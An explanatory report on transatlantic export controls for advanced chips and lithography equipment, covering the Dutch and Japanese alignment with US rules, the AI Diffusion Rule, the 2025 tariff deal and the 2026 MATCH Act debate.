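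If ASML and its Japanese competitor Nikon had kept selling to China, American toolmakers would have lost business because of the US controls, and China would still have obtained much of what it needed. The United States therefore wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to join in.

### Alignment through The Hague

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023, but their governments did not publish it and said little about its terms. They negotiated outside the TTC, and the Commission was not a party, although it speaks for the EU on trade. EU members other than the Netherlands had no vote on the decision, which affected their companies too, including Germany's Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with optics and lasers.

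In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that new controls were coming. The government published them on 30 June as a national control list under Article 9, and they took effect on 1 September. They covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, along with some equipment for depositing materials. The main test for the immersion machines was whether they could line up one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. Japan introduced controls on 23 types of equipment that July.

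The United States went further in October 2023. Alongside the new chip rule, BIS extended its control to machines with an error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories, even if they had hardly any American parts. ASML now needed an American licence to ship two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the Netherlands to these factories.

BIS exempted machines from the American requirement if the exporting country controlled them itself, much as the Russia rules exempted partner countries. The Dutch government used this exemption by requiring its own licence for both models from 7 September 2024, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of BIS. The Dutch government regained control over exports from its territory, but only by adopting a threshold the United States had chosen.

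The Dutch government also tightened controls in individual cases. ASML said on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a licence for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. In April 2025 the government expanded its control list again to cover some measuring and inspection equipment.

### Why the EU followed only in part

In early 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said that the EU fully agreed with the American aim of denying China the most advanced chips. But he could not commit the member states, and the EU's common control list still depended on the multilateral regimes.

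The Wassenaar Arrangement was the natural forum for a shared control on chips and chipmaking equipment, but Russia, one of its 42 members, could veto any proposal and had strong reason to do so after 2022. The deadlock also served the interests of China, which is not a member.

In its January 2024 White Paper on export controls, the Commission proposed EU-wide controls on items that most regime members had supported but a few had blocked. It also wanted an earlier review of the Dual-use Regulation, better coordination before a member state adopted a national list, and a forum where senior national officials could agree common positions. It did not ask for the power to issue licences, but a larger role for the Commission was still sensitive. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and governments with large defence or technology industries did not want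 Brussels to decide what they could sell.

The list update of September 2025, in force since 15 November that year, put the first of these proposals into practice. The Commission added items that had not received formal approval at Wassenaar, on the grounds that member states had already committed themselves to controlling them. The new entries include quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and advanced computing chips and assemblies. So the EU now does control some advanced computing chips, but its control differs from the American one in several ways:

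- It applies to exports to any country outside the EU, whereas the American rule is aimed at China and a group of other countries.
- It comes with no common policy of refusing sales to China.
- It covers exports from the EU. It does not follow Chinese companies around the world, reach chips made elsewhere with European tools, or restrict what EU citizens do for foreign employers.

If the Chinese cloud provider in Frankfurt buys controlled chips from a German dealer, it may need an American licence, but it does not normally need a European one because the chips stay inside the EU. The US and EU also set separate technical thresholds, so a company has to check a chip against both lists.

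### The dispute over following the United States

The American case starts from a change of aim, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described in September 2022. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". This policy has no obvious stopping point. As China's factories improve, the controls have to cover older machines to have the same effect, as roughly happened with ASML's machines between 2023 and 2024.

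The Dutch government never adopted this aim. It argued for controls on specific technology that posed a security risk, whatever the destination. Its published reasons included keeping Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoiding dependence on other countries and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The last of these is fairly close to the American position. Country-neutral rules still treat countries differently in practice, since a factory in Taiwan can expect a licence and an advanced one in China cannot. But the Dutch approach lets officials approve harmless sales, and it is easier to defend against the charge that the Netherlands is following American orders.

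European companies worried most about lost sales, but the controls did not cause an immediate collapse. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because ASML was filling old orders and probably also because Chinese factories were buying while they still could. The longer-term risk is that Chinese toolmakers get customers they would never have won against ASML. BIS similarly acknowledged in its 2023 rule that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps the controls left.

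China can also retaliate. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their controls, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics, would require licenses. The Chinese government cited national security. Given the timing, the move was probably retaliation, though it may have been a response to the American controls as much as the Dutch ones. When a commenter raised the risk of retaliation, BIS replied that such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. The United States can take that position more easily than a smaller country whose largest technology company depends on exports.

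The complaint about consultation is harder to settle. One commenter told BIS that a unilateral approach would alienate allies and make the American lead harder to keep. BIS said it had since discussed the controls with allies, but it defended acting quickly in 2022, saying a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. ASML's sales in 2023 suggest that the risk of stockpiling was real. The Dutch took almost six months to put their announced controls in place, which gave Chinese customers plenty of warning. But confidential talks with a few governments beforehand would have avoided most of this risk, and the TTC's members had said they wanted to consult each other on this kind of control.

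The strongest evidence that gaps between allies' controls can defeat them comes from Chinese chip factories. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Analysts who took the phone apart concluded that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as the A100's. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines and reportedly relied on ASML's immersion machines, bought before the controls. Closing such a gap late has limited effect, since a new licence requirement does not remove machines already in China.

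The American decision to license H200s has made the case harder to put to Europeans. A Dutch official can fairly ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines while Nvidia gets permission to sell advanced chips. American supporters of the sales answer that a chip is used up in a few years and keeps its buyer dependent on Nvidia, whereas a lithography machine can help China make its own chips for decades. The distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that China will accept the dependence. The Chinese government's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would rather build its own industry, which requires the machines that the Netherlands and Japan control.

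## US measures that reach European chip buyers and toolmakers

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 mainly affected what European companies could sell to China. In January 2025 the United States also moved to limit how many AI chips much of Europe could buy. In 2026 Congress took up a bill that would put ASML's sales to China under American law unless the Dutch government adopted matching controls.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

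A week before Joe Biden left office, BIS released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

- **First tier:** 18 close partners could buy chips with few limits. Ten of them were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.
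- **Second tier:** Most other countries faced quotas. This tier included the other 17 EU members, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece.
- **Third tier:** BIS would continue to refuse most sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance, the measure from its 2023 chip rule. A second-tier country could import 790 million units in total through 2027. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824, so the quota equalled about 50,000 of them. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards the quota. Companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger allowances, and a government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States that included aligning its export controls.

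A cloud company building a data centre with 60,000 H100s would face no national quota in Germany, but in Poland the project would exceed the whole country's quota and the company would need one of the special allowances. Moving chips from a German site to a Polish one would also count as a re-export under American law, although goods normally move freely between EU countries.

The Commission objected to this division of the single market. On the day of the announcement, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Nvidia also opposed the rule.

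On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second reason was close to the Commission's objection, but the administration also wanted to sell more American chips, so it is hard to tell how much that objection mattered.

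### The chip purchases in the 2025 tariff deal

The EU–US joint statement of 21 August 2025 again linked access to American chips to alignment with US security rules. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

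At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the sum would buy at least a million chips, many times the quota BIS had set for a second-tier country. But the statement is not a purchase contract. Private companies buy most of the chips for European data centres, and the Commission cannot order them to choose Nvidia.

The tariff part of the deal has moved further than the chip part. Huang (2026) reports in *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards* that the European Parliament approved the agreement in an emergency vote after President Trump set a deadline of 4 July 2026 and threatened 25% tariffs on cars and car parts. It is unclear how much European buyers have spent towards the $40 billion, or whether the two sides have agreed on the security requirements. The EU added advanced chips to its control list in November 2025, but not on the basis of this deal.

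### The suspension of two AI models in June 2026

Europeans also depend on American permission for AI models that run on servers in the United States. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the Commerce Department, which cited national security. European users regained access on 1 July.

The Commission warned that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", nearly the same words she and Šefčovič had used about the chip quotas 17 months earlier. She also said the loss of access showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. Users outside Europe lost access too, so the order is weak evidence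 that Washington saw Europe as a particular risk, but it did show how quickly the US could cut off European customers.

### What the MATCH Act covers

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have longer-lasting effects. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the U.S. House bill on 2 April. The Senate version followed on 13 April with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

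Baumgartner then offered a softer version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee meeting on 22 April. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the changes to objections from allies and American technology companies.

| | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
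| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Export licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at advanced chip factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| ASML's immersion machines | All models, named in the text | Covered through a US control list category |
| Chinese chip companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |

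The substitute would still restrict three kinds of business with China:

- **Key equipment for any Chinese factory.** This means machines and parts that China and other "countries of concern" do not produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. There is an exception for existing factories that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's memory chip plant in Xi'an.
- **Almost any equipment for key factories.** These are plants that make advanced chips, restricted facilities of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chip tools.
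- **Servicing at key factories.** The definition includes installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

The bill would remove the minimum-share rule for American parts, which kept most of ASML's immersion machines outside American law in 2022. It would cover foreign products with any controlled American content, and products containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip.

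The bill would matter most for machines already in China, which need spare parts and regular maintenance. If ASML's engineers could not get licences to work on them, Chinese factories would gradually find it harder to keep them running well. China would also have a stronger reason to train its own engineers and make its own parts.

### The deadline for allies

American officials would have to start negotiating with allied governments as soon as the bill became law. They would have 90 days to list the equipment and factories concerned and 120 days to report to Congress on the talks. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied country making such equipment had matching controls, or name the countries that did not. If the substitute's timetable became law at the end of December 2026, the 240-day deadline would fall in late August 2027.

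The commerce secretary could extend it once, by up to 60 days, with the agreement of the secretaries of state, defense and energy. The allied government would already have to be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards alignment, and the extension could not harm American companies' technology lead over their allied competitors. Europeans who suspect the bill protects American industry as well as security can point to the second condition.

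If a country missed the deadline, the commerce secretary would have to impose American controls on its exports. The secretary could claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine directly or restrict the American components that ASML needs. The substitute lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the components officials should consider, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes these in San Diego. BIS would also write to the chief executives of the affected companies to explain the controls and the penalties for breaking them.

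The Netherlands could gain an exemption from the American controls by adopting equivalent ones. If American officials later decided that the Dutch government had weakened its controls, for example by granting too many licences, they would have to reimpose their own within 60 days. The Dutch government would still issue licences, but American officials would judge how it did so. The 2022 exemption from the Russia rules used a similar incentive, but for controls that European governments already wanted.

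### How much discretion the president would keep

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents the bill as taking decisions away from the Commerce Department, but Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to decide how aggressively to apply it. Both are partly right. The substitute contains no presidential waiver, sets mandatory deadlines, and requires action once they pass.

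But the president's appointees would decide which extra machines count as key equipment and whether an ally's different rules have "the same practical effect". They could also approve individual sales, because a presumption of denial allows exceptions, unlike a policy of denial. An administration that has licensed H200 chips for China could approve many such sales. ASML could not rely on these licences for long, since a later president could stop granting them without a change in the law.

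These decisions would also be hard to contest in court, because the substitute applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. ASML would find it harder to challenge a restriction, and supporters of the bill would find it equally hard to force a reluctant administration to impose one.

### The Megaspeed affair and the defence bill

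The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. In July, *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, reported that the Senate version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter urging House leaders to keep the three chip provisions.

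Reiners thought the MATCH Act unlikely to become law until the Megaspeed affair broke in the autumn. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and the affair brought new reports of chip smuggling to China through Singapore. It also weakened Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who according to Reiners had persuaded Trump to enforce the chip controls laxly. Members of Congress who wanted tougher controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment gained influence.

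The scandal over American chips smuggled in Asia is weak evidence that ASML's lithography machines could be smuggled too. Smugglers can hide chips in ordinary cargo, but a lithography machine weighs many tonnes and needs specialists to install it. ASML could still lose sales because of the scandal.

In November the Commerce Department also moved to block Chinese AI companies from using data centres outside China, a practice the 2023 rule did not cover. If the limits cover Europe, a European data-centre operator with Nvidia chips might have to turn away Chinese customers even though EU law allows it to serve them.

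### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act mainly argue that American companies should not bear the burden of controls alone. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group, complains in its *STATEMENT* on the bill that Dutch and Japanese companies face no matching restrictions, so they can sell and service tools that American companies cannot. John Moolenaar, a Republican co-sponsor, promised a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*.

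The difference between US and Dutch controls is real but easy to exaggerate. The Netherlands already requires licences for ASML's more capable immersion machines, though it has not adopted a general policy of refusing licences for sales to every Chinese-owned factory.

The security argument is stronger, because China depends heavily on foreign machines to make its most advanced chips. But Chinese factories already have many of these machines and make large numbers of simpler chips with them. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, therefore overstated the argument when he said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", as quoted in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

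Congress also acted because the administration would not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the United States had not substantially updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. The bill is therefore a way for Congress to bind the administration as well as US allies.

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June, arguing that a sovereign country must decide its own export controls. It also has a large commercial interest, since China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's annual revenue, according to Reiners. ASML would probably not lose all of that revenue directly, because the bill spares existing foreign-owned factories and does not automatically cover every older machine. ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, would also lose orders. Zeiss has warned that the measures would burden European companies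 disproportionately.

Reiners adds that China might punish the Netherlands to deter other countries from following Washington, and that American pressure could strengthen anti-American politicians in Europe. Retaliation is a realistic worry because China responded quickly to the EU's July 2026 sanctions. A political backlash is harder to predict. The EU has become tougher on trade with China, but European governments care more about protecting their industries than about holding back Chinese AI.

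Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's opposition to a US chip export control bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. With the TTC apparently dormant, several ministers raised the issue with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who joined by video link. Šefčovič told reporters afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

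dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU shared the American goal but warned against coercive measures. In early December, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, and his trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, prepared to travel to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026).

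### Is there really no leakage?

Šefčovič also defended the EU's export controls as effective and said there was "no leakage", Euronews reported in *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). That is not true of European technology in general. The EU adopted measures against Kyrgyzstan and other transit countries because controlled goods were reaching Russia. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia.

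Šefčovič was probably thinking of chipmaking equipment for China, where his claim is easier to defend. There is little public evidence of anyone smuggling complete, export-controlled ASML machines into China, but know-how and parts have reached the country. In early 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, possibly in breach of export controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen, partly with components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype had not yet produced working chips.

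Most of the American complaint is about legal sales, so "leakage" is not an accurate term for it. Even if European authorities enforced every existing rule perfectly, SMIC would still have the ASML machines it bought before the controls. Better enforcement would not satisfy supporters of the MATCH Act, who want the Netherlands to prohibit more. The bill would do little about stolen data or engineers who change employers, although its limits on parts could make second-hand components harder to get.

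### European doubts about Pax Silica

The United States has also sought closer alignment by agreement. Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips. The EU joined in June 2026, according to a Commission spokesman cited in RIA Novosti's *Евросоюз присоединился к проекту Pax Silica, заявили в Еврокомиссии* (2026).

By November, Washington wanted to turn the alliance into a broader economic security pact. Euronews reported in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) that EU governments objected to vague definitions, wording about superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The definitions were broad, with "sensitive technologies" including software, materials and know-how, and "critical infrastructure" ranging from ports to digital platforms.

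The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with nine other countries, none of them in the EU: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow that week, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Financial Times. It is unclear whether they did. The declaration sets up working groups, including one on technology security, but contains no common control list or binding limits on exports to China. Signing it would therefore not have given the Netherlands the matching controls that the MATCH Act demands.
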